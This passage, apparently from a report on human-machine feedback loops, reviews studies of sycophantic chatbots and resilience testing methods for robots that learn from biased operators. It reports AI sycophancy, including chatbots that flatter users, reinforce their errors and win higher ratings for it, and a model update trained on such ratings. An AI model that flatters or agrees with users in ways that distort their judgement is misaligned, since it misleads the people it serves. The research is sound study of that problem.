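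Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so they could not compare these 19 people with heavy users who came to no harm. The same support group supplied many of the logs and all of Morrin's reports, so the two sources are not independent.

Mehta and colleagues found two-way influence in these logs in the sense economists call Granger causality, which establishes order in time but not cause. Radio and television have also supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. An experiment could separate these explanations, but deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical.

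### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

Researchers can test milder effects safely. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes an experiment in which 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. They told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example. After three rounds, the results depended strongly on how the chatbot chose its examples.

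| Examples from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by the chatbot without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both that guess and the true rule. True examples can therefore mislead people, as true facts did in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. The experiment covers more of the loop than most, because the chatbot's examples depended on the user's error and the researchers knew the right answer. But it lasted about five minutes, and 16% of the random-examples group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose examples fitted their guesses.

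In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the *Science* study mentioned earlier, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people talk to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. On a seven-point scale, those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those with a non-sycophantic one, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on such ratings would reward the chatbot that had distorted users' judgement.

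In a second experiment, 804 people read a written conflict and one chatbot reply, either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The difference in how right the two groups felt was about twice as large as in the first experiment. However, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the human consensus that the person was in the wrong, so the result compares agreement with correction and does not show how much agreement alone contributed.

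In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks, and they did not come to rate themselves significantly higher against the average person. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the absence of correction rather than from sycophancy itself.

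The sycophantic chatbot did lower people's satisfaction with real-world social contact, which averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. By the end, its users were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

These results count against the idea that agreement steadily makes ordinary users more certain. However, Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after each conversation, so the experiment tested repeated exposure to an agreeable chatbot that could not carry what it learned about a user into the next conversation.

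### An assistive robot that learns its user's slips

In one case from research on assistive robots, a machine learns a person's errors in order to correct them. People with severe motor impairments can control a powered wheelchair with a sip-and-puff interface, which responds to hard and soft breaths in and out. A user may puff hard when they mean to puff softly, or forget which breath gives which command.

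In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall built a system that measures both kinds of slip for each user. In one exercise, the screen showed a command and the participant chose the matching breath. In another, the screen showed the name of a breath and the participant tried to produce it. Because each exercise had a right answer, the system could estimate how often each person missed it and what they did instead.

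The system combines these estimates with what the person probably wants to do at that moment. Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff changes its mode, and the situation makes it 90% likely that the user wants to move forward. The interface registers a hard puff. This user's soft puffs come out hard 30% of the time, and their intended hard puffs come out hard 90% of the time. The probability that the user meant to move forward is then

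(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 75%

If the system's confidence that a breath was a mistake is high enough, it either blocks the command or replaces it with the intended one. Otherwise it leaves the command alone. In a test with ten people and a simulated robot, the assistance reduced the time they needed, the number of mode changes, and their mental workload and frustration.

The exercises gave this system a reference, which the warehouse robot lacks when it learns. But they cover only cases where the user's breath doesn't match the command they intended, not cases where they chose the wrong command. The system also needs a model of what the user tends to do, which designers can learn from that person's driving. If the user habitually drives too close to people, the system would then treat this as intended and help them do it.

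The experiment measured task performance and preference, so it doesn't show whether assistance changes how well people control their breath. If the system always treats a person's hard puffs as soft ones, that person has less reason to practise puffing softly.

An operator's errors may also come partly from the controls. In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues restricted a joystick and a head-operated interface to the same few commands as the sip-and-puff device. People then performed worse with both, and differences between the interfaces shrank. If a system learns an operator's bias with one set of controls, that bias may therefore no longer match the operator when the equipment changes.

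### How much of the loop each case covers

| Case | Did the system learn from its user? | Did the user measurably change? | Was there an outside reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Yes, from many users' ratings | Not reported | A written standard, but no release test for sycophancy |
| Harm reports (Morrin and colleagues) | Unknown | Described, not measured | Raters' judgement of unverified accounts |
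| Chat logs (Mehta and colleagues) | Within a conversation | Their messages changed, but nobody measured their beliefs | Labels for implausible claims |
| Number puzzle (*A Rational Analysis*) | Within a conversation | Yes, in confidence | Yes, the true rule |
| Personal conflicts (Cheng and colleagues) | Within a conversation | Yes, in judgement and intentions | Partly, the human consensus on similar conflicts |
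| Three-week study (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Within a conversation, then reset | Yes, in social satisfaction, but not in certainty | No |
| Sip-and-puff control (Gopinath and colleagues) | Yes, before assistance began | Not tested | Yes, the prompted commands |

None of these cases combines a system that retains what it learns from a user, a measured change in that same user, and an outside reference. The only robot among them is simulated.

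The same questions apply to other machines that could learn from their users. A car might adapt its following distance to its driver. To test for the feedback loop, researchers would have to measure the distance the driver keeps with the system switched off, before and after months of use, and compare both measurements with a fixed safe distance. A companion robot might adapt its conversation to its user, and the user's beliefs or time spent with other people might change. The robot's designers would have trouble choosing a reference, because there is no standard for how much company a person should seek from a machine.

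A robot run by a language model could have the same problems as the chatbot. If a warehouse operator kept telling the robot that it was too timid, it might store the complaint and plan closer passes on later shifts. The chatbot studies make this plausible, but they don't show how much such complaints would change a robot's movements, especially if a separate controller enforced a minimum distance.

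### Why the loop would be hard to see in a robot

People noticed the GPT-4o problem quickly because the change was sudden and affected a very large number of them. A robot that adapts to one operator changes slowly, and nobody else uses that version of it.

Ordinary variation can hide such a slow change. Suppose the gaps an operator leaves when steering alone have a standard deviation of 15 cm, because aisles and pedestrians differ, and the operator's average gap falls by 2 cm between two months. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an assessor would need about 2 × (2.8 × 15 / 2)² ≈ 880 passes steered alone from each month. An operator who mostly lets the robot drive may never make that many.

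Even a clear change would have several possible explanations. Over the same months, the operator gains experience, the site rearranges its shelves and the manufacturer updates the software. To separate the robot's influence from these other causes, researchers would need to compare the operator with similar operators whose robot does not learn. They could not ethically let a robot teach people to crowd real pedestrians, so they would have to use a simulator or a harmless task.

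Case reports are also less likely to reveal the problem. The reports that Morrin and colleagues studied exist because someone noticed a change and blamed the chatbot. Even then, accounts written by others mentioned a loss of insight far more often than accounts by the people affected. An operator who has come to see 50 cm as normal will see nothing to report, and colleagues may not notice a 10 cm difference. Accident records may not reveal the problem either, because a pedestrian given 50 cm of clearance instead of 60 cm is nearly always unharmed.

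## What it means for a human and robot to fail a resilience test

Accident records and operators' own reports are unlikely to reveal the feedback loop, so finding it would require a deliberate test. A resilience test applies a defined disturbance and measures how much function a system loses and how fast it recovers. A human and robot fail if their joint performance falls below a limit the tester set in advance, or takes too long to recover. They can fail together even if each would pass alone. For example, a robot may correctly hand over control when its camera fails, but the operator may take too long to restore performance after hardly steering for months.

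The tests described here used decision aids and simulated vehicles. They measure how people cope when a machine fails, but none of them involves a machine that learns from a biased operator.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

A reliable system does its job consistently under normal conditions. A warehouse robot that leaves pedestrians 60 cm of space on 999 of 1,000 ordinary passes is reliable, but this doesn't show how it would drive with a dirty camera lens. If it still leaves 60 cm then, it is robust to that fault. If the gap shrinks to 48 cm and returns to 60 cm two days later, the robot is not robust to the fault but has recovered from it, and engineers also count recovery as resilience.

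*The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) defines a resilient system as one that can keep performing as required by adjusting before, during or after a disturbance. By this definition, a robot that returns to 45 cm after every fault is not resilient, because the rule requires 60 cm. The definition also covers continuous stress, such as an operator's steady bias. Most tests use a sudden failure instead.

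*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) sorts the many uses of the word "resilience" into four groups. The warehouse examples in the last column are invented.

| Account | What a resilient system does | How the warehouse pair could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returns to normal after a disruption | The gap stays at 48 cm after someone cleans the lens |
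| Robustness | Withstands a disturbance without losing performance | The gap shrinks while the lens is dirty |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretches beyond its usual limits when surprised | The pair copes with ten pedestrians in an aisle but not with twelve |
| Sustained adaptability | Stays able to adapt as conditions change | The site rearranges its aisles and the pair drives as before |

These aims can conflict. For example, composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make it harder to rebound from damage, according to the Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*.

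Woods works mainly with the third account. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he contrasts it with brittleness, a system's sudden collapse when events push it past its limits. Emergency departments avoid such a collapse by changing how they work when a disaster brings in far more patients than usual. Woods warns that people easily become overconfident about where a system's limits are.

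Two of the breakdowns Woods describes resemble the loop, although he writes about organisations, not learning robots. Groups can work at cross-purposes when each meets its own goals but together they undermine a shared one. Similarly, a robot that learns to match its operator needs fewer corrections, which suits both, but the pair gets worse at keeping to 60 cm. Organisations can also get stuck in an outdated approach by explaining away the evidence against it. Woods gives the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* as an example.

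### The performance curve

Engineers usually measure resilience by plotting performance over time. Many call the plot a resilience curve, but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve", because the plot shows performance. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the usual measures into magnitude, duration, area and rate.

Suppose the robot's lens gets dirty and its daily average gap over the next five days is 48, 54, 60, 60 and 60 cm. Compared with a baseline of 60 cm, its performance is 80% on the first day, 90% on the second and 100% after that. The deepest loss is 20%, the loss lasts two days, and performance recovers by 10 percentage points a day. The area between the curve and the baseline is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 days, equivalent to the robot failing completely for 0.3 days. A robot that stayed at 48 cm for all five days would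 have the same deepest loss but an area of 1 day.

These figures depend on what the assessor counts as performance. Poulin and Kane reviewed 273 publications in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (2021) and concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to this choice. *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) shows how the choice affects results at the Oroville dam in California, which nearly collapsed in 2017. The dam's resilience score depended on whether the assessors looked at storing water or releasing it, and on the period they covered. In the warehouse, an assessor who counted deliveries per hour might see an improvement as the robot passed closer to people.

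A single curve also shows only how a system responded to one event. In *Do we practice what we preach?*, Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024) recommend combining curves from different disturbances. In their example, a dike holds back a flood, so the pumps behind it go untested, although they are part of the system's ability to cope. Likewise, testing a robot with a dirty lens shows little about how it responds to a biased operator.

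### The Resilience Stress Test

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, applies the performance curve to people who receive advice from an AI. The Resilience Stress Test measures how well they still do a task when the advice gets worse. A person's performance at time *t* is *q*(*t*), and *q*₀ is their performance before the change. Dividing one by the other gives the normalised performance:

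*p*(*t*) = *q*(*t*) / *q*₀

The deepest loss, *D*, comes from the lowest point that *p* reaches:

*D* = max(0, 1 − lowest *p*)

The retained function, *FR*, averages the loss over *K* equal blocks of trials after the change:

*FR* = 1 − (1/*K*) × Σ max(0, 1 − *p*ₖ)

Performance above the baseline counts as no loss, so a very good block cannot cancel a bad one. In the dirty-lens example, *D* is .20 and *FR* is .94.

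Liu tried the measures on data from an earlier experiment in which 100 people chose chess moves over 30 trials with advice from an AI. In one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after trial 20. In a comparison group, it rose from 20% to 80%. The table shows the group whose advice got worse.

| Trials | Quality of advice | Share of good final moves | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
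| 11–20 (baseline) | 80% | .696 | 1 |
| 21–25 | 20% | .208 | .299 |
| 26–30 | 20% | .328 | .471 |

The deepest loss is 1 − .299 = .701, and the retained function is the average of .299 and .471, or .385. The moves players chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the loss came from the advice rather than from harder chess problems. Players began to adapt in the last five trials, but of the 48 whose baseline was high enough for an individual score, only four recovered to 90% of that baseline.

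The score combines two losses, because these players stopped getting good advice and started getting bad advice at the same moment. Even a player who ignored the AI from trial 21 onwards might have fallen below .696, which players had reached with the AI's help. A player who copied every suggestion would have retained about 20/80 = .25.

The score also depends on which trials set the baseline. When Liu used all of the first 20 trials instead of trials 11–20, retained function rose from .385 to .443. The players' moves after the change were the same, but including the earlier trials lowered the baseline.

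### Resisting bad advice and using good advice

Some AI advisers are wrong only occasionally, so there is no lasting drop to plot. For these, Liu takes only the cases where the AI is wrong and compares people's answers before and after they see its advice. *B*⁻ is the share of correct answers before the advice, *CP*⁻ is the share afterwards, and the difference is

Δ⁻ = *CP*⁻ − *B*⁻

Liu calculated these measures for two earlier studies, one on judgements about art and one on dermatology. Participants in each study made 24 judgements, and the AI was wrong on five of them. The art participants were not experts, while those in the dermatology study had worked in the field for 15.5 years on average.

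| Measure | Art (244 people) | Dermatology (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before wrong advice (*B*⁻) | .512 | .510 |
| Correct after wrong advice (*CP*⁻) | .340 | .439 |
| Change (Δ⁻) | −.172 | −.071 |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | .666 | .851 |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | .306 | .100 |

Bad advice harmed the dermatology group less, but its members corrected only a tenth of their mistakes when the AI was right. A general reluctance to change their minds may have partly protected them. The tasks and the people differed too much to compare the two groups directly.

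In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, with a correlation of −.419. Someone who never changes an answer has a Δ⁻ of zero, which looks like perfect resilience, but they also get no benefit from the AI. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance with good advice alongside performance with bad advice. A warehouse operator who overrode every pass would avoid a faulty robot's mistakes, but would also replace a good robot's 60 cm with their own 50 cm.

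Comparing people's answers after advice with their first answers can change how a result is interpreted. In a study of trip planning with 258 people, the share of correct answers after wrong advice ranged from .209 to .721 across six versions of the task. Most of the apparent difference in resilience between levels of complexity was already there before people saw any advice. On average, the wrong advice lowered their score by only .016.

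In a study of logical reasoning with 249 people, some participants misjudged their own performance, and a tutorial cut their average error in self-assessment by about a third. But participants did no better on the cases where the AI was wrong. Teaching operators to judge their own ability may therefore not protect them from a robot's errors.

Liu's paper is a single-author preprint that reanalyses five existing datasets with 1,074 participants in total. Liu developed the method while looking at these data, so they aren't an independent test of it. All five datasets concern decision aids, and no participant steered a robot.

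### Measures for people and robots together

Zieba, Polet and colleagues (2009), in *Resilience of a human-robot system using adjustable autonomy and human-robot collaborative control*, measured resilience for a person and a robot as one system. Adjustable autonomy means that the system can change how much the robot does by itself while it is working. The robot can do more when the operator is busy, and the operator can take over when the robot gets stuck. Zieba and colleagues defined a recovery rate:

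*PR* = errors that either partner corrects / errors that either partner makes

The experiment used a simulated ground vehicle that had to reach a goal on a map with obstacles. Under traded control, the robot drove and the operator could take over. Under what the researchers called shared control, the operator planned the route and the robot followed it. The researchers counted takeovers as recoveries and divided them by an estimated 35 opportunities for error on the map. Their anticipation rate compared the number of route points the operator set in advance with the number of likely conflicts.

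A low recovery rate can mean that the human and robot prevented trouble instead of recovering from it. Under shared control, the recovery rate was 1.9% to 3.1%, but the anticipation rate was about 75% when the robot had to avoid every obstacle and about 15% when it could drive over some of them. Under traded control, the recovery rate was 38.1% in one condition and 13.1% in the other, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which condition was which. Zieba and colleagues call the results preliminary.

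In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (2023), Grimm, Gorman and colleagues examined how teams reorganise after a failure. A navigator and a photographer worked with a pilot to photograph targets from a simulated drone. The two believed the pilot was an autonomous system, but it was an experimenter following a script. Twenty-two teams took part in the first experiment and 30 in the second. Sometimes a screen stopped showing information the team needed. At other times the pilot failed, for example by repeatedly asking for the same information or flying on before the photographer had taken the picture.

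The researchers recorded the state of the team's messages, controls and aircraft every second. They calculated how varied these states were within a moving two-minute window and treated greater variety as a sign that the team was reorganising. For each failure, they measured how long the variety took to become unusually high, to peak, and to return to normal.

Teams reorganised more during failures than in routine flight, but strong and weak teams reorganised by similar amounts, so the amount alone did not show whether a team was coping. How quickly a team settled after a failure seemed to matter more. In the first experiment, teams whose aircraft's speed, altitude, heading and similar states settled sooner after a pilot failure also photographed the target more efficiently, with correlations of about −.3. This link is tentative because the researchers examined 192 correlations in that experiment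 and the pattern varied between types of failure.

Grimm and colleagues also compared a team's efficiency on the target where the failure occurred with its efficiency on the next one. In one example, the score rose from 622 to 935 out of 1,000, a gain of 313. In another, it rose only 36 points, from 938 to 974, because the failure had hardly affected the team. But a team that does badly on both targets also shows a small gain, so the change in score alone can't distinguish it from a team that does well on both. In the study, 29 teams usually did well on both targets and 19 usually did badly on both.

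### Why these tests can miss the loop

These tests disturb the machine or its surroundings. The chess adviser gets worse, the pilot stops understanding messages, or the vehicle meets an obstacle. In the warehouse, the disturbance is the operator's error, and the robot's behaviour comes to match it. The operator then has no reason to notice a failure and no better judgement to rely on instead.

An error that neither partner notices can also distort the recovery rate. Suppose the robot gets stuck ten times during a shift and the operator frees it eight times, a recovery rate of 80%. If the robot also passes 90 people too closely and neither partner treats this as an error, the true rate is 8 out of 100, or 8%. To find those 90 errors, an assessor would need to measure the robot's distance from every person it passes.

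Liu's Δ⁻ has a similar weakness. If the operator misjudges which side of an aisle is wider and the robot has learned the same misjudgement, the robot's suggestion matches the operator's first answer. The operator keeps that answer, so Δ⁻ is zero and the robot appears harmless. But the first answer may already be worse than it would have been months earlier, as participants' answers were in the faces experiment after repeated work with a biased classifier. Adjusting for the first answer would then remove part of the harm the assessor wants to measure.

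A recent baseline hides drift in the same way. Suppose the robot's gap has drifted to 45 cm when its lens gets dirty. If the fault reduces the gap by the same percentages as before, the gaps over five days are 36, 40.5, 45, 45 and 45 cm.

| Robot | Baseline | Deepest loss (*D*) | Retained function (*FR*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60 cm | .20 | .94 |
| Drifted | 45 cm, its recent average | .20 | .94 |
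| Drifted | 60 cm, the site's rule | .40 | .705 |

Measured against its recent average, the drifted robot scores exactly as well as the new one and appears to recover completely, even though it never returns to 60 cm.

Waiting for stable performance before setting the baseline would not help. In the first example of the loop model, the robot's gap changes by only about 0.4 cm between updates 15 and 20. A tester could reasonably take that as stable, but the robot had already exceeded the site's limit of a 12 cm shortfall at update 8.

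Automated analysis can build in the same assumption. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, trained software to recognise the stages of a performance curve so that analysts would not have to mark them by hand. The training data came from simulated wireless networks in which some transmitters failed 40 seconds into a run and later came back. Because performance returned to its earlier level, the researchers gave the period after recovery the same label as the period before the failure.

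The software then estimated overall resilience measures for a simulated airport in bad weather, a system it had not been trained on. Its best versions had average errors of about 2% to 10%. The software works when a disruption has a clear beginning, which slow drift lacks. Software that learned to treat a steady curve as normal might also treat a robot that steadily leaves 45 cm as normal.

### A test with a biased operator

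The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found little guidance on how to test human-AI teams at the limits of the AI's abilities. It also found that the US Department of Defense had no system for regularly checking whether its AI had drifted. A test for the loop would need to combine both kinds of check, with the operator's bias as the disturbance. For the warehouse robot, it could have five steps:

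1. Fix the reference. The tester records the 60 cm rule and the acceptable shortfall before the test, and does not recalculate them from later driving.
2. Measure the partners apart and together. On the same simulated aisles, the tester records the gaps left by the robot alone, the operator alone and the pair.
3. Introduce a bias. The tester alters the operator's camera view so that every gap looks 10 cm wider. Participants agree beforehand that the display may be misleading, but do not know how.
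4. Let the robot learn. The tester updates it from the operator's driving after each session and repeats the measurements after every update.
5. Remove the bias and measure recovery. The tester restores the accurate view, continues the updates, and counts how many it takes for each partner and the pair to return to within 2 cm of the rule.

In the fourth step, the tester must measure the operator alone, with the altered view. If the operator at first leaves 50 cm with this view and later leaves 47 cm, the operator has changed, because the view was the same both times. The tester must also measure the robot with its stored memory and user profile loaded.

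Measuring the operator and the robot separately helps to locate the problem. If only the robot changes, it is copying the operator without influencing them. If the operator also changes in the same direction, the robot may be reinforcing their bias. To rule out practice or fatigue as the cause of the operator's change, the tester needs a second group with the same altered view and a robot that does not learn. A third group, with an accurate view and a learning robot, would show whether the robot drifts without a biased operator.

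The length of the test matters as much as its design. The next table shows what the robot alone would leave in two earlier examples, one where the loop settles (*w* = 0.5) and one where it runs away (*w* = 0.9).

| Updates so far | Gap if the loop settles | Gap if the loop runs away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 cm | 60.0 cm |
| 4 | 51.1 cm | 57.5 cm |
| 8 | 47.5 cm | 54.5 cm |
| 12 | 46.0 cm | 51.0 cm |

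If a robot must leave a gap of at least 48 cm, both robots would pass a test that stopped after four updates. After 12 updates, the robot in the settling loop fails, but the one in the runaway loop still passes, even though it is more dangerous in the long run. The gap in the runaway loop shrinks by 2.5 cm over the first four updates, 3.0 cm over the next four and 3.5 cm over the last four. A robot should therefore fail if its gap is too small or is shrinking at an increasing rate.

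The test also needs a limit for recovery. In the settling example, if the operator's bias were removed after 12 updates, the robot would still be about 3.7 cm short of the rule six updates later. If the site required recovery to within 2 cm by then, the pair would fail this part of the test as well.

A simulator makes such small differences easier to measure because it can repeat the same aisle and pedestrian. If this reduced the standard deviation of an operator's gaps from 15 cm to 5 cm, detecting a 2 cm change in that operator's average gap would take about 100 passes per measurement instead of 880. The tester would still need many operators because people differ in how strongly a machine influences them.

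A simulator can also compress a year of monthly updates into two weeks, but the operator may not change that quickly. If it takes months of exposure before 50 cm looks normal to the operator, a two-week test would underestimate the robot's influence. The artificial bias may also make recovery look too easy, because it vanishes when the tester restores the camera view, while a real operator may keep a habit long after learning that it is wrong.

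## Tools for assessing joint operation before and during use

A simulator test with a biased operator takes many sessions and covers only the disturbances its designer thought of. Engineers can use quicker tools before delivery to work out how the loop could arise, and other tools after delivery to find out whether it has. Most of these tools were designed for machines that do not learn from their operators, so many need adjusting before they can detect a slowly growing bias shared by operator and machine.

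### Hazard analysis on paper

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control rather than of single parts. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, is wrong for the situation, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too short. The analyst then looks for reasons a controller might act that way. Engineers use the resulting list of unsafe actions and their possible causes to derive safety requirements.

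In the warehouse, the loss is an injured pedestrian and the hazard is a gap below 60 cm. One unsafe action is a joystick correction that narrows the gap from 60 cm to 50 cm. The operator might make this correction because the camera makes gaps look wider, and the robot then learns from it because its software treats corrections as good driving. The diagram would also show that neither the operator nor the robot receives a measurement of the gap.

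STPA can reveal the loop before anyone builds the robot, but only if the analyst includes learning in the diagram. It doesn't show how fast the bias would grow or where it would stop.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by Erik Hollnagel, starts from everyday work instead of hazards. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as "steer past a pedestrian" and "update the robot". Each function has six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, control and available time. The analyst then describes how each output normally varies and maps how these variations could combine.

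Suppose the operator hurries on busy shifts and leaves a 45 cm gap, but leaves 55 cm on quiet ones. A busy shift has 300 passes and a quiet one has 100. A robot that gives every pass equal weight learns to leave 47.5 cm, even on quiet shifts. FRAM suits such problems because it doesn't require any step to fail. But like STPA, it depends on the analyst's knowledge of the work, and a standard analysis doesn't give probabilities.

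*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a related method for the design stage. The analyst draws the activities of human and machine side by side, marks each point where one passes something to the other, and checks each point against a list of possible failures. One question on the list is whether the machine's unacceptable responses have a persistent structure, which is close to the definition of bias used here. The analyst then traces each failure to its causes and effects, and looks for where the design amplifies or dampens it.

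Larwood and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If controllers repeatedly get recommendations they can't understand, they may start to ignore the AI or accept its recommendations anyway. The method thus allows for an operator who changes with experience. However, Larwood and colleagues leave for later work a way to analyse failures that depend on time, which would include a slowly growing bias.

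### Simulated operators with a known bias

A simulated operator is a program that stands in for the person. The tester gives it a bias, such as a 10 cm shortfall, connects it to the robot's real learning software and runs years of updates in a few hours. The simulation reports the gap after each update. Because the tester set the original bias, any increase is easy to measure.

Making the program realistic is difficult. A tester can compare its driving with records of real operators that were not used to build it, checking both the average gap and the spread. But a program can pass this check and still respond wrongly to the robot. In the loop model with *a* = 1.2, the robot ends up 12 cm short if it has no influence on the operator (*w* = 0) and 60 cm short if it has a strong influence (*w* = 0.8). Records of people steering alone, before they had worked with the robot, would fit both versions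 equally well.

To estimate *w*, the tester needs to see how people respond to different robots. Suppose real operators work in a simulator with two robots that do not learn, one leaving 60 cm and the other 45 cm. If the operators fall 5 cm short with the 60 cm robot and 12.5 cm short with the 45 cm one, a 15 cm difference between the robots has shifted the operators by 7.5 cm, so *w* is about 0.5. An afternoon's trial would probably give too low a figure, as would a two-week simulator test.

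### Model checking with an operator model

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a system meets a requirement, instead of relying on repeated simulation. The engineer supplies the states the system can be in, the probability of moving from each state to the others, and the requirement. The software takes every possible sequence of states into account.

Suppose each monthly update has a 30% chance of narrowing the robot's gap by 4 cm and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Three such changes take the gap from 60 cm to 48 cm. The probability of reaching 48 cm is 2.7% after three updates but about 75% after twelve. If the chance per update is 10%, the probability after twelve updates is only 11%. The method can therefore reveal a slow drift that a three-month trial would probably miss, but the result depends heavily on how the operator is assumed to behave.

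Costen, Rigter and colleagues built such an operator model for a different purpose in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (2022). Their controller decides at each step whether a person or an autonomous program should control the robot. It can't observe the person's condition, so it estimates that condition from results. In one example, a drone has to take good photos at four places. An alert person takes a good photo 90% of the time, a tired person 30% and the autonomous program 60%.

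If the controller is 80% sure that the person is alert and the next photo is bad, the probability of alertness falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%

The person's expected success rate is then 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3 ≈ 52%, so the program, at 60%, is more likely to take a good next photo.

In 2,000 simulated missions, this controller used less fuel than one that modeled the person as tiring after a fixed number of steps. It also performed well when people tired sooner than its model predicted. In a second test, with the computer game *Angry Birds*, two programs simulated a strong and a weak human player. The weak one ignored obstacles, so it was in effect an operator with a known systematic error. The controller again did better than one that modeled every player as the same average player.

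Costen and colleagues solved their model approximately by sampling possible futures, which is planning rather than model checking. A model checker could use the same kind of operator model, but two features of that model would keep the feedback loop from showing. First, how people change while not in control depends only on their own current condition, so watching the robot cannot influence them. Second, the controller rates people by whether a photo is good, a standard outside the loop. If the controller instead counted a pass as good whenever the operator accepted it, it would rate a biased operator highly.

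An engineer could add a state for an operator who has become used to 50 cm, and make that state more likely after many close passes. The probabilities would have to come from experiments with people. In *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) rated verification with a human in the loop as "nascent", which they use for approaches with little work so far but some promising early results.

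*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to several robots that share one operator. Each robot that would benefit from help submits a bid, and the highest bidder gets the operator. The bid includes a bonus for what the system would learn about the operator's ability, and this bonus improved overall performance. A warehouse could use the same idea to choose when an operator should steer alone, so that the robot's maker gets up-to-date measurements.

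### People in a simulator

A human-in-the-loop simulator replaces the operator model with a real person. The tester supplies scenes, faults and a working version of the robot's software, and records what the person does and how the pair performs. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a University of Virginia experiment in which pilots flew a simulated surveillance drone during cyberattacks. With support from a program called Sentinel, they chose between recovery options that differed in quality and in how much time they took. After each mission, the pilots recorded their reasons and how confident they were.

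The researchers wanted to know whether a pilot and a program together would choose better solutions than either alone. They warned that the findings could be invalid if the simulation did not match real missions closely enough in immersion, interactivity and complexity. A warehouse operator who knows nobody can get hurt might also steer closer to simulated people, and the tester could mistake this for the robot's influence.

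Testers can often use an existing simulator. A project summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute identified 19 candidate simulators for research on human-machine teams and compared them by how much they make the partners depend on each other, how closely they match the intended use, and how sophisticated a machine partner they can run. To reveal a shared bias, a simulator must also be able to retrain the robot between sessions and keep its memory of the operator, because the drift cannot build up if every session starts with a new robot.

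### Joint activity testing

Joint activity testing examines how a human and machine perform together as the task gets harder. The tester prepares cases of increasing difficulty in which the machine performs well, moderately or badly, and has people work on them with and without the machine. This produces curves of performance against difficulty. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method should help testers anticipate how a pair will respond to untested situations.

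In an invented warehouse test, the operator and robot together leave 58 cm of clearance with two pedestrians in the aisle, 55 cm with six and 52 cm with ten. The operator alone leaves 50, 49 and 48 cm. The pair does better in every case, but its clearance shrinks three times as fast as the operator's. If both trends stayed linear, the pair would lose its advantage at 18 pedestrians, which is more than the test included.

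AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by the method's developers, describes the largest trial, which used a decision aid. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw no AI output, a predicted risk of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the annotations.

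The nurses distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. If their ratings of concern without AI averaged 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a result 100% worse would eliminate the 3-point difference, and a result 120% worse would mean they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower than other patients. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change these results.

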